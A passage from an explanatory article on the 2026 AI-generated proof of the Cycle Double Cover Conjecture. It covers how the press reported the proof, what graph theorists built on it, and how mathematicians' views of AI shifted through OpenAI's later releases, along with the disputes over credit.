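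The Bahraini newspaper Al-Bilad also reported the story on 20 July, in *"شات جي بي تي" يثبت فرضية رياضية استعصت على العلماء* (2026), with a headline about ChatGPT proving a mathematical hypothesis that had defied scientists for 50 years. The opening is almost a translation of Howlett's and repeats the weakest part of Scientific American's explanation, that all it took was telling the AI not to give up.

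Al-Bilad added that OpenAI had used the model "in ChatGPT", which OpenAI never said. OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and Scientific American's headline used "ChatGPT" as shorthand. The difference matters to a reader who wants to try the same thing, because an ordinary ChatGPT conversation doesn't run 64 agents.

### Reports that called the proof unchecked

Reporters disagreed about whether OpenAI had proved the conjecture or only claimed to have. King of Computer Media, a Taiwanese technology site, was the most confident, reporting on 14 July that the model had completed the full proof. Eden AI, a company that sells access to AI models, was among the most cautious. Its mid-July blog post, *GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, warned that nobody had independently verified the proof and that peer review could take months.

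Eden AI also contrasted the proof with those that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had produced for International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaProof writes its proofs in a form a computer can check, while OpenAI had released three pages of ordinary mathematical prose. Most general reports missed this useful distinction, but it was becoming outdated, because OpenAI published its Lean code that same month. Spencer told readers about the code and explained what it could and couldn't guarantee. The Decoder and Scientific American didn't mention the code.

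| Outlet | Date in 2026 | Status of the proof, as reported | Later versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | Mid-July | Full verification still pending | Same on 25 August |
| DoNews | 12 July | No peer review or formal verification yet | No update known |
| Scientific American | 14 July | "Seems to have settled the question" | Same on 17 September |
| King of Computer Media | 14 July | Full proof completed | Revised on 5 August |
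| Eden AI | Mid-July | Not independently verified | No update known |
| BFM.ru | 17 July | Proved, according to the headline | No update known |
| Yuzhny Federalny | 20 July | Mathematicians have begun checking | No update known |
| Al-Bilad | 20 July | Proved, according to the headline | No update known |
| Spencer | About 20 July | "Currently a claim" | Same on 29 July |

Caution was reasonable in the first few days because earlier attempts to prove the conjecture had failed. Carmesin had publicly confirmed the proof by 21 July, which made caution less reasonable. The Substack edition of Spencer's article, *AI solves 50 year old maths problem*, still included the phrase "if it holds" eight days after that date, and The Decoder still described verification as pending five weeks after it.

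None of these outlets seems to have published a follow-up, and news sites rarely revisit old articles. Graph theorists announced their verdict on a specialist blog and in papers for each other, where few journalists would have seen it. The press coverage therefore ends at "seems to have settled", and someone who searched for the story in September would have found more doubt about the proof than experts still had.

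### The outlets that passed it over

Quanta Magazine and New Scientist, which both cover mathematics closely, appear not to have reported on the proof. The Russian popular science site N+1 and technology site Habr don't appear to have covered it either. On 3 August Quanta published a long feature on AI and the Erdős problems, which moves from the unit distance result in May to OpenAI's ten results of 1 August without mentioning the July proof. The Cycle Double Cover Conjecture isn't one of Erdős's problems, so it fell outside the feature's subject.

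The German press similarly covered results from before and after the Cycle Double Cover proof, but only The Decoder seems to have covered the proof itself. Christoph Drösser wrote about the unit distance result for the weekly Die Zeit in June, in *Hier kommt die Beweis-Maschine* (2026) ("Here comes the proof machine"). In October the science magazine Spektrum reported on several hundred new AI proofs in *OpenAI veröffentlicht hunderte neue KI-Beweise*.

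Part of the reason is probably how OpenAI released the proof. This time no companion paper explained why the result mattered, so journalists had to spend the summer holidays looking for an expert who had read the proof. Bloom and Alon were among the few who had commented publicly.

A bigger story followed on Sunday 19 July, when Levant Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, announced in a post that an AI model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another. It holds that one can always recover the input from the output if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere. In *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, published in Fortune two days after the announcement, Roytburg (2026) reported that the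 post had drawn more than 20 million views.

This result was also much easier for a journalist to trust. The determinant of Alpöge's map is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends three different points to the same place. Anyone with suitable software can confirm both facts by calculation. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Fortune that a Lean check was complete by the time he woke up on Monday. Roytburg lists earlier successes of AI in mathematics, including the 2025 Olympiad and the unit distance result, but not the proof OpenAI had released eleven days before. On 24 July, *В математике начинается новая эпоха* (Antipov, 2026), on the Russian site SecurityLab, announced a new era in which old conjectures were collapsing one after another. It opened with the unit distance result, which Roytburg also lists.

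The Jacobian counterexample helps explain why the few outlets that covered the proof didn't return to it once graph theorists had confirmed it, since by then editors had a newer result to write about, on a problem that sounded older. It can't explain why so few outlets covered the proof in the nine days before the counterexample appeared.

Coverage of another GPT-5.6 result that same week showed how much the credit in a headline depends on whether there is a person to name. Dmitry Rybin, a graduate of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, had used GPT-5.6 Pro to find a counterexample to the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, a problem about network flows that had been open for about 30 years. On 23 July, Life.ru's *Математик из Нижнего Тагила опроверг с ChatGPT гипотезу 30-летней давности* (2026) credited "a mathematician from Nizhny Tagil", Rybin's home town, "with ChatGPT". A day later,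 Nikitas (2026) reported in HuffPost Greece's *Το ChatGPT κατέρριψε μαθηματική εικασία 30 ετών* that ChatGPT had demolished the conjecture after four short prompts.

OpenAI's paper on the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture named nobody, so newspaper editors couldn't put a person's home town in the headline. The people behind the two-page prompt had still contributed a good deal more than four short messages.

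## What graph theorists built on the proof

Graph theorists were using the theorem within weeks. Some results followed immediately because older papers had proved them assuming that every bridgeless graph has a cycle double cover. The proof's method was harder to reuse. By December 2026 it seems to have led to one substantial paper, which counts double covers, and the best-known strengthenings of the conjecture remained unproved.

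### Results that followed at once

In 1994 Hong-Jian Lai, Xingxing Yu and Cun-Quan Zhang studied connected bridgeless cubic graphs with *n* vertices and no parallel edges. They showed that, with one exception, any such graph that has a double cover has one with at most *n*/2 cycles, as Adrian Bondy had conjectured. Oum points out that OpenAI's theorem guarantees the double cover, so the result no longer depends on assuming one. The six faces of a cube, for instance, form a double cover, but the cube also has one with at most four cycles. The exception is K4, the graph with four vertices and an edge between every two. Its six edges must each be covered twice, and no cycle in K4 has more than four edges, so a double cover needs at least three cycles.

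The theorem also implies the strong embedding conjecture for cubic graphs, which says that any connected bridgeless cubic graph can be drawn on some surface, without crossings, so that the border of every region is a cycle.

The widest extension concerns binary matroids. A binary matroid can be described by a table of zeros and ones, in which a set of columns is a cycle if each row has an even number of 1s in those columns. A graph's table has a row for each vertex and a column for each edge, with 1s in the rows of the edge's two ends. Its cycles are exactly the graph's even subgraphs. In a binary matroid, a bridge corresponds to a column that belongs to no cycle.

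Some binary matroids have no such column and still have no double cover. The standard example, called F7*, has seven columns and seven nonempty cycles. Each cycle contains four columns, so the count that rules out a double cover by the seven subgraphs of Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger also rules one out here. In 1989 Ury Jamshy and Michael Tarsi proved that, if the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture holds, a binary matroid has a double cover whenever every column lies in a cycle and no sequence of deletions and contractions (the matroid version of shrinking an edge to a point) turns it into F7*.

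The bound of eight even subgraphs doesn't carry over to these matroids. In one family that the theorem covers, the elements are the edges of a graph and the "cycles" are its cuts. A cut is the set of all edges between one group of vertices and the rest. If the graph has *n* vertices and an edge between every two, the *n* cuts that each separate a single vertex form a double cover, since every edge has two ends. Nathan Linial, Roy Meshulam and Tarsi had shown that a double cover of this graph needs at least *n* cuts when *n* is at least five.

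### Counting double covers

Before OpenAI's proof, Hušek and Šámal had conjectured from computer experiments and special cases that every connected bridgeless cubic graph with *n* vertices has at least 2^(n/2 − 1) different double covers. K4 has exactly that many, with one double cover made up of its four triangles and the other of its three cycles of length four. After the proof came out, they used its equations to settle their conjecture for 3-edge-colourable graphs.

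Two-digit labels are enough for these graphs. The right-hand sides can all be zero, which guarantees a solution, so one only has to count the solutions. There are 7*n*/2 unknown digits and 3*n* equations, one of them redundant, which leaves 2^(*n*/2 + 1) solutions. Each double cover appears four times, once for each label that can be added to all the starting labels, so dividing by four gives the conjectured number.

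Snarks need three digits, and the count for them is less exact. Every nowhere-zero flow gives a solution, and a cubic graph has exponentially many such flows. But many flows can lead to the same double cover, because there may be many ways to distribute eight labels among its cycles. The number of ways is small if the cover has few cycles, which must be true if all its cycles are long, since their lengths add up to only 3*n*. Hušek and Šámal obtain exponentially many double covers for every cubic graph that has no cycle shorter than 16 edges and stays connected when any two edges are removed. The 16 depends on a count of flows that was unpublished in July. With a simpler count that they prove themselves, the minimum cycle length rises to 28.

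These graphs include many of Kochol's snarks. Their long cycles hindered earlier attempts on the conjecture, but this argument relies on those cycles.

Hušek and Šámal also found a link with planar graphs. A connected bridgeless cubic graph is planar exactly when the equations have a solution for every nowhere-zero flow with five-digit labels. The equations can fail to have a solution when the labels have more than three digits, and with five digits such a failure shows that the graph is not planar. Hušek and Šámal used GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable for drafts of the paper.

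### Kintali's version

Kintali presents his proof as fundamentally different from OpenAI's, describing his own as "graph-theoretic and combinatorial in nature". He draws a triangle for each vertex, with sides representing the three edges that meet there, and puts a three-bit label at each corner. He then shifts the labels of whole triangles until the two sides representing each edge match.

The triangles are a good way to picture the argument, but the mathematics is the same as in OpenAI's proof. Their corners carry the labels that OpenAI's proof places around a vertex. Kintali rules out 0 = 1 using "testers", which are OpenAI's dual vectors written as strings of digits. He acknowledges that his flow is the same kind of object as OpenAI's, though it comes from a different theorem.

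It is harder to say how independently he reached it. By his account, he wrote a four-stage strategy and asked Codex to apply it to open problems related to the conjecture. Codex listed eight such problems. Over many rounds, he supplied ideas from graph theory, made Codex work through examples, and had it look for gaps and fix them. He gives no dates for these sessions. Both his paper and OpenAI's single out a special edge at each vertex, although neither proof needs one. Two separate searches could have made the same arbitrary choice, particularly since Codex runs on OpenAI's models, but his paper doesn't include enough information to confirm that they did.

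### The prompt, used on another conjecture

Nikolay Ulyanov, an independent researcher in Berlin, used OpenAI's prompt rather than its equations. In *Graph Puzzles III.1*, he proves a conjecture of Gert Sabidussi about connected graphs in which every vertex has an even number of edges, at least four. Such a graph has a closed route that uses every edge exactly once. Sabidussi conjectured that, for any such route, the edges can be split into cycles, none of which contains two edges that are consecutive on the route.

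Ulyanov colours the edges with the four two-digit labels. Consecutive edges along the route must have different colours, and each colour must appear an even number of times at every vertex. The edges of one colour then split into cycles, none of which contains consecutive edges. If every vertex has four edges, alternating two colours along the route is enough. But the route passes three times through a vertex with six edges, so alternating would put an odd number of edges of each colour there. With four colours, Ulyanov can allow three patterns at each vertex. The problem is to choose the patterns so that the colours balance everywhere.

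The balancing conditions are quadratic, so the 0 = 1 test that OpenAI's proof relies on doesn't apply. Ulyanov instead uses a theorem that Claude Chevalley and Ewald Warning published in 1935. It implies that a system of binary equations has an even number of solutions if the degrees of the equations add up to less than the number of unknowns. Some of the solutions counted this way have a forbidden pattern at one or more vertices. Once Ulyanov removes those, an odd number remains, so there is at least one solution without a forbidden pattern.

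The theorem also gives a double cover of any cubic graph with a cycle that passes through at least one end of every edge. Shrinking each piece outside the cycle to a point turns the cycle into a closed route of Sabidussi's kind. Extending Ulyanov's four colours back through the pieces gives four even subgraphs that together contain each edge of the cycle once and every other edge twice. Adding the cycle itself as a fifth subgraph completes the double cover. The shrinking step comes from Fleischner, who, according to Zhang, died in October 2025 while preparing a book in which double covers were to be a major subject.

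Ulyanov describes the proof as "essentially due to gpt 5.6 pro", and he has formalised the theorem in Lean. The proof took two iterations of a prompt similar to OpenAI's and a couple of extra hints. This is good evidence that the prompt was useful for more than one problem, although the hints gave the model more help than OpenAI reports giving.

### Five even subgraphs instead of eight

In the early 1980s Uldis Celmins and Myriam Preissmann independently conjectured that five even subgraphs are always enough. Hušek and Šámal translated this into a condition on flows by allowing only five of the eight labels: 000, 001, 010, 011 and 100. To check a nowhere-zero flow, one marks every vertex that meets an edge with flow label 100, then deletes all the edges whose flow label begins with 1. The flow satisfies the condition if every remaining connected piece contains an even number of marked vertices.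 The conjecture is true exactly when every bridgeless cubic graph has such a flow.

Unlike in OpenAI's proof, the whole problem here is choosing the flow, and Hušek and Šámal don't know whether the present methods can solve it.

Another approach uses perfect matchings, which are sets of edges that meet every vertex exactly once. It concerns claw-free cubic graphs, which, if they have no parallel edges, are the cubic graphs in which every vertex lies on a triangle. In 2019 Anush Hakobyan and Vahan Mkrtchyan proved that the five-subgraph conjecture is equivalent to the statement that four perfect matchings can cover all the edges of any bridgeless claw-free cubic graph. *Covering Bridgeless Claw-Free Cubic Graphs with Perfect Matchings* (Zhou and Wang, October 2026) proves that five are enough, and that four can cover at least 299/315 of the edges, or about 95%. It still treats the five-subgraph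 conjecture as open.

A third approach, based on a conjecture Jaeger made in 1988, failed in July. He conjectured that the edges of any bridgeless cubic graph can be mapped to edges of the Petersen graph so that three edges meeting at a vertex always map to three edges meeting at a vertex. This would have given every such graph a double cover by five even subgraphs, because the Petersen graph has one, and the edges mapped to each of its five subgraphs would form an even subgraph of the original graph.

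An account on X posted a 68-vertex counterexample to the Petersen Coloring Conjecture and credited it to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. In August a researcher named Putman, also using an AI model, published two more with 112 vertices. In *Disproving the Petersen Coloring Conjecture*, Goedgebeur, Jooken and colleagues (2026) explained why these graphs violate the conjecture and built two smaller counterexamples with 52 vertices, which they verified by hand. Each consists of three identical pieces around a central vertex, and the proof shows that none of the nine ways to colour a piece fits with its neighbours. They also checked more than seven billion graphs with 38 vertices, using about 12 years of processor time, and found no counterexample, so the smallest has between 40 and 52 vertices.

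All five of these graphs do have double covers by five even subgraphs, so they don't disprove the five-subgraph conjecture. But the most elegant reason for believing the conjecture no longer holds.

### Directed covers and Tutte's 5-flow conjecture

A double cover is orientable if one can direct its even subgraphs so that the two containing each edge run along it in opposite directions. Dan Archdeacon and Jaeger conjectured that every bridgeless graph has an orientable double cover by five even subgraphs. OpenAI's method does not give these directions, because adding and subtracting binary labels produce the same result.

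Such a cover would prove Tutte's 5-flow conjecture. If 1 unit of flow goes around the first directed subgraph, 2 around the second, and so on up to 5, each edge carries two of these flows in opposite directions. Its net flow is then the difference between two different numbers from 1 to 5, which is at least 1 and at most 4, as a 5-flow requires.

Tutte had understood the smaller cases since the 1940s. Zhang notes that a cubic graph has an orientable double cover by three even subgraphs exactly when it is bipartite, meaning that every edge runs between two groups of vertices. These are also the cubic graphs with a 3-flow. Tutte's theorem on four directed subgraphs gives the same kind of equivalence for 4-flows, and the conjecture of Archdeacon and Jaeger continues the pattern.

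Nobody appears to have proved it. A proof would also have settled the five-subgraph conjecture, which Zhou and Wang still list as open. Work on flows did come close to Tutte's conjecture by another route. It is enough to consider graphs that stay connected when any two edges are removed. Replacing every edge of such a graph with three parallel copies gives a graph that takes at least nine removals to disconnect. If the copies can be directed so that, at every vertex, the number leaving and the number entering differ by a multiple of five, then each original edge carries a net flow of 1 or 3. This flow balances modulo 5, which is enough to produce a 5-flow.

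*The Modular Nash–Williams Theorem* (October 2026) proves that such directions exist whenever disconnecting the graph takes at least ten removals. The remaining step from ten to nine may be hard. *Jaeger conjecture and Jaeger-Zhang conjecture* (November 2026) explains that counterexamples constructed by four mathematicians in 2018 rule out the corresponding step when five is replaced by any odd number from eleven upwards. Those counterexamples don't cover five itself.

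### Six perfect matchings

The Berge–Fulkerson conjecture states that every bridgeless cubic graph has six perfect matchings that together contain each edge exactly twice. The edges outside a perfect matching form an even subgraph, so equivalently, six even subgraphs can cover every edge four times. Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger proved in 1983 that seven are enough.

The new double covers don't help much with removing the seventh even subgraph. In a fourfold cover by six even subgraphs, all six have to pass through every vertex, whereas in OpenAI's construction only three of the eight pass through any given vertex. Jaeger's conjecture about the Petersen graph would have implied the Berge–Fulkerson conjecture, and Goedgebeur and colleagues checked that the five known counterexamples to Jaeger's conjecture satisfy Berge–Fulkerson.

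Zerafa describes an equivalent form, due to Claude Berge, in which five perfect matchings cover every edge at least once. Zhou and Wang therefore proved Berge's version for claw-free graphs. The general problem was still unsolved in November, when *Covering dense r-graphs by perfect matchings* (2026) stated both versions as conjectures.

### Beyond cubic graphs

Bondy also conjectured that every bridgeless connected graph with *n* vertices and no parallel edges or loops has a double cover with at most *n* − 1 cycles. Oum says that this doesn't follow immediately from the method, and the reduction to cubic graphs shows why. Replacing vertices with rings creates two new vertices for every edge of the original graph. If the original has 100 vertices and an edge between every pair, the new graph has 9,900 vertices. Bondy's bound for the original is 99 cycles, but the theorem of Lai, Yu and Zhang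 allows up to 4,950 for the new graph, and shrinking the rings may split some of those into more.

The same vertices are an obstacle to strong embeddings. Where three edges meet, the discs sewn into the cycles always form a single patch of surface around the vertex. With four edges *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, two cycles might pass through *a* and *b* and two others through *c* and *d*. The discs then form two patches that touch only at the vertex, so the result is not a surface. Proving the general conjecture requires a double cover that avoids this at every vertex, but OpenAI's proof does not control which edges a cycle joins at a vertex once the vertex's ring has shrunk.

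Oum listed both problems as open in August, and neither seems to have been solved since. On 6 October OpenAI released a large collection of new results, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 37 groups of these results in combinatorics. None of their titles mentions either problem, five even subgraphs, orientable covers, 5-flows or Berge–Fulkerson, though the selection is not the full catalogue. The closest problem on the list is a conjecture of Erdős and Tibor Gallai about splitting the edges of a graph into cycles and single edges, with the number of parts at most proportional to the number of vertices. That problem uses each edge once and allows single edges, so it doesn't yield Bondy's bound.

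## Views of AI as a research mathematician, August to October 2026

In July the experts who commented on the proof mostly offered reassuring explanations. They said the model had combined old tools, kept going where a person would have given up, and found an easy proof that people had somehow missed. Over the next three months, the view that AI works by recombining known ideas held up fairly well, but the view that this succeeds only on problems that were easier than they looked became very hard to defend in October.

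The July proof had little to do with that change. No mathematician seems to have publicly credited it with changing their mind, and later accounts of AI's progress tend to omit it. OpenAI itself skipped it on 1 August, going straight from the unit distance result in May to ten new results. Quanta Magazine called the unit distance result "the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model".

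The influence of the unit distance result may be part of the reason. By August OpenAI could list five papers that built on it. In one, Bloom, Sawin and two others disproved another well-known conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. The Cycle Double Cover proof settled a question, but its method has been much harder to reuse.

### The congress in Philadelphia

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, changed his tone about AI that summer. Willison quotes a June profile in IEEE Spectrum that described him as "neither dismissive of AI nor fearful". At the time, Tao looked forward to "big mathematics", large collaborations in which people would do the creative parts and AI would do most of the technical work. On 24 July, two weeks after OpenAI released the Cycle Double Cover proof, he told the International Congress of Mathematicians that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values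 and practices".

Howlett's *The summer AI ate math* describes that lecture against the background of the Jacobian counterexample, which came days earlier, and ChatGPT's solution of "two other titanic open problems" just before it. One of the two is presumably the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture. If so, Howlett had changed his mind about it as well. In July he had cited it as an example of the "easy" problems that AI companies look for. By September he thought that any of the three results would have been enough to win a young mathematician a tenure-track job a few months earlier.

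In July, Andrew Sutherland had expected more easy solutions to "supposedly 'hard' problems". At the congress, he told Howlett that mathematicians "may be the canary in the coal mine" for other professions. The two remarks are compatible, because if many respected open problems have easy solutions, a machine that finds them can do a large part of a mathematician's job.

Jacob Tsimerman, who received a Fields Medal at the congress, used the press conference to announce that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. According to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he was "quite confident" that AI would very shortly be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do".

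None of them singled out the July proof, but it was unusual among that month's results because the model had proved a conjecture rather than disproved one. Counterexamples had disproved the Jacobian, Dinitz–Garg–Goemans and Petersen Coloring conjectures, and on 30 July, as The Algorithmic Bridge recounts, Philip Marathon announced that the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture was also false. In May, Gowers had taken comfort in the thought that a machine might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but the proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture was harder to explain that way.

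### The ten results of 1 August

The ten results came from an internal version of Astra, OpenAI's next major model. They include new limits on how densely balls can be packed in high-dimensional space, a disproof of a conjecture of Alain Connes about groups, and solutions to three Erdős problems. OpenAI first said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

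People at OpenAI prepared the manuscripts with the model's help and took responsibility for their correctness, whereas in July the company had left the writing to Codex. This time OpenAI also published Lean proofs of every result immediately. Knight had announced the Cycle Double Cover proof without any code. According to OpenAI's page, the ten solutions together cost roughly $2,000 in tokens, although Willison understood the figure as the cost of each one. At $200 a problem, each would have been cheaper than the July run, if the estimate on Hacker News is right.

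The most discussed of the ten concerns groups, collections of operations that one can combine and undo, like the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if shuffles of finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, and the model constructed one that isn't. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned at first. He then read the paper as he would a person's, and he and some colleagues found that its key step combined ideas from two papers, from 2016 and 2019.

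Andreas Thom, who co-wrote both papers, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary", similar to what Bloom had said about the July proof. In *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Howlett concluded, as in July, that the model's trick was "superhuman patience for assembling puzzle pieces" and not a profound leap.

The dates make this conclusion less comfortable than it was three weeks earlier. Graph theorists had had the ingredients of the Cycle Double Cover proof for 41 years, whereas group theorists had had both of Thom's papers only since 2019. A seven-year gap on a problem that specialists were actively working on looks much less like an oversight.

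Fournier-Facio pointed out that the same dates also undermined OpenAI's claim about a decade without progress, and the company changed its wording. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in the paper itself, and blamed "the big PR machine that wants to sound as impressive as possible".

Steven Miller of Yeshiva University made a more serious accusation. The new sphere-packing bound depends on an argument that Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016, and OpenAI's paper presented it as OpenAI's own. Miller said that the company was "running roughshod over the work of others" and that the pattern "points to research misconduct". Bloom had only called the missing citation in July "a shame". The 1983 paper he wanted OpenAI to cite does not include the step that finishes the proof, whereas Miller's complaint was about an argument essential to the new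 bound. People had prepared the August manuscripts, so OpenAI could not blame the omission on a model.

The August results did not show how much the technology had improved since July. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether Astra was a big jump over Sol, the model behind the Cycle Double Cover proof. OpenAI had again left out the number of failures, so outsiders could not tell whether the results came from a better model or from more attempts. Senén Barro of the University of Santiago de Compostela told Science Media Centre Spain, in *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, that all ten problems were interesting but varied in difficulty.

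### Navier–Stokes, and other people's unpublished work

On 8 September OpenAI announced that a still stronger internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The question is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or its velocity can grow without bound in a finite time. The model proved that the velocity can grow without bound, at least when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The official statement of the problem allows such a force, though proving this without a force would be a stronger result.

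Nobody had thought this problem was easy. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports, from the company's figures, that about 10,000 agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote some 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. That is roughly 10,000 times the output estimated for the July run. If all the agents worked throughout, their combined working time was about a century. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. One can still call this patience, but no longer the kind a discouraged mathematician in the 1980s could have supplied by trying a few more labellings.

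The dispute over credit was also of a new kind. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, the Anthropic researcher who had announced the Jacobian counterexample, had been working privately on closely related problems for about a year. They used several AI models, including OpenAI's Codex, and built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez Zoroa on how an external force can make a flow break down. According to Buckmaster, they had key results on two related systems of equations by 15 August and verified the first AI-generated proof in Lean a week later. They were still making the proof readable when OpenAI started its own effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems.

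Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had learned of the direction from their work, and whether their private Codex sessions had played a part. OpenAI replied that it had not looked at their data but could not rule out that "de-identified data" from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the rumours had prompted the effort, but said the two approaches "appear to be different".

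Buckmaster also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had pushed to exclude Alpöge from authorship because Alpöge worked for a competitor. OpenAI disputes this account of the private conversations, and TNW found no independent account of them.

In July, any reader could settle the question of credit by comparing the 1983 paper with OpenAI's, but in September the relevant evidence was inside the company. Three days after the announcement, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, signed a declaration warning that competition between AI companies could damage mathematics. Yet on the morning of the announcement, Buckmaster wrote that "the sheer magnitude of what frontier models can now do" was "a far bigger story" than his complaint, Scientific American reported.

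### The collection of 6 October

Four weeks later OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 sets of results in 17 fields, a collection in which the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture would have been one entry among many. The Russian site N+1 reported the release the next day, in Samoilova's *Внутренняя модель OpenAI получила 372 новых решения математических задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's internal model obtains 372 new solutions to mathematical problems").

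OpenAI also disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, a figure Bloom had noted was missing in July. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, calculate from OpenAI's descriptions that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. By that count, the model fully solved about 234 problems, just under 6% of those it attempted.

Bloom had guessed in July that the conjectures within AI's reach were "likely only a small proportion of open problems", and 6% is a small proportion. But he was thinking of conjectures that need only existing theory and "a lot of patience and belief", and the October list is hard to describe that way. It includes proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, on which much of the theory of approximate computation depends, and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that keeps the zeros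 of the zeta function a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Tim Santens, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought of the latter result as "complete science fiction". Alex Kontorovich, quoted at the start of The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), said of the release that a human who had done this would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked".

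Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist, looked through the section on his own field and found "almost all the major open problems". He had expected such a day, but about a year later than it came. He noticed some people still saying that the solved problems in their fields were not so important, and wrote, "I guess I had already passed that stage."

Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, and he had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun. The model used the trick, and that paper, in two solutions that "could not be farther apart". Both recombined known tools, as people had said of the July proof, but Sauer called them "deeply creative" and remarked that mathematicians also get by on a few tricks that they apply again and again.

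The July prompt's detailed instructions for managing subagents were the clearest human contribution to the proof. By contrast, OpenAI says that a single agent produced almost all of the October results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly $100 to $1,000. So a typical October result cost about as much as the July proof, with much less organisation. The Hacker News user mNovak had predicted that later models would work out strategies like those in the July prompt for themselves. The October results fit this prediction, though OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of them.

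Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a wider count from December, found a similar share. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples make up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. It classes 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. Those six months include the July proof but not the unit distance result. By December, the Cycle Double Cover proof, which in July had looked like an exception among counterexamples, looked like an early example of the kind of result AI usually produces.

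### Papers too long to read

A specialist could read the July proof in a day, but the August paper runs to nearly 250 pages across about eight fields, so no single person could referee it. Henry Wilton, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, named three October results in his area that he cared about and said there were at least ten more. He expected checking and digesting the proofs to take months, and found the write-ups "vary wildly in quality".

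| Release in 2026 | Results | Reported effort | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July | 1 | 64 agents, just under an hour | Published separately that month |
| 1 August | 10 | About $2,000 in tokens for all ten | All ten |
| 8 September | 1 | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours | Yes |
| 6 October | 372 | About three hours of computing each, on average | Complete for 42% |

Readers had done the checking in July, but most of these results had to be checked in Lean, and by October fewer than half of them had been. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues". Within four days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. They also note that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Formally stating a problem about hyperbolic groups or von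 Neumann algebras takes many more definitions than stating the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, and fewer people can tell whether those definitions are right.

The gap between checking a proof and understanding it widened further in November, when Alpöge and Claude proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and with it the Riemann hypothesis. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) ("Young mathematicians lose heart: a survey from MIT's mathematics department") reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. Members of the Lean community compiled the code and confirmed that it passes, but people had not yet worked out how the argument works. Theo's formalisation of the Cycle Double Cover proof is about 3,000 times shorter.

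Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the practical value of the October results depends on this kind of understanding. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), he writes that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could do "all sorts of new things" with them. Graph theorists had already done this with the July proof. At the October pace, few results will get that much attention.

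Besides the volume, Wilton objected that OpenAI had named no authors and submitted nothing to journals. He took this to imply that mathematics was "no longer a human endeavour". The July paper had also named no authors, and hardly anyone had minded. OpenAI had explained in August that claiming human authorship for a proof that an AI system generated entirely would misrepresent both the system's contribution and human work. That is a reasonable answer about authorship, but it doesn't tell readers whom to ask about a proof.

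Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT would rather mathematicians cared less about ownership. In *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026), published the day before the October release, they note that models can produce a decent result "within an hour", with little or no human help. This description fits the July run well. They conclude that universities should hire people based on talks, discussion and mentoring, and stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability.

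### What early-career mathematicians said

The best evidence on attitudes comes from a survey by three mathematicians at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. They first surveyed graduate students in their own department, then opened a longer form to others from 17 September to 8 October. It spread through departmental mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth. They received 268 anonymous responses from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% were from graduate students and the rest from postdocs.

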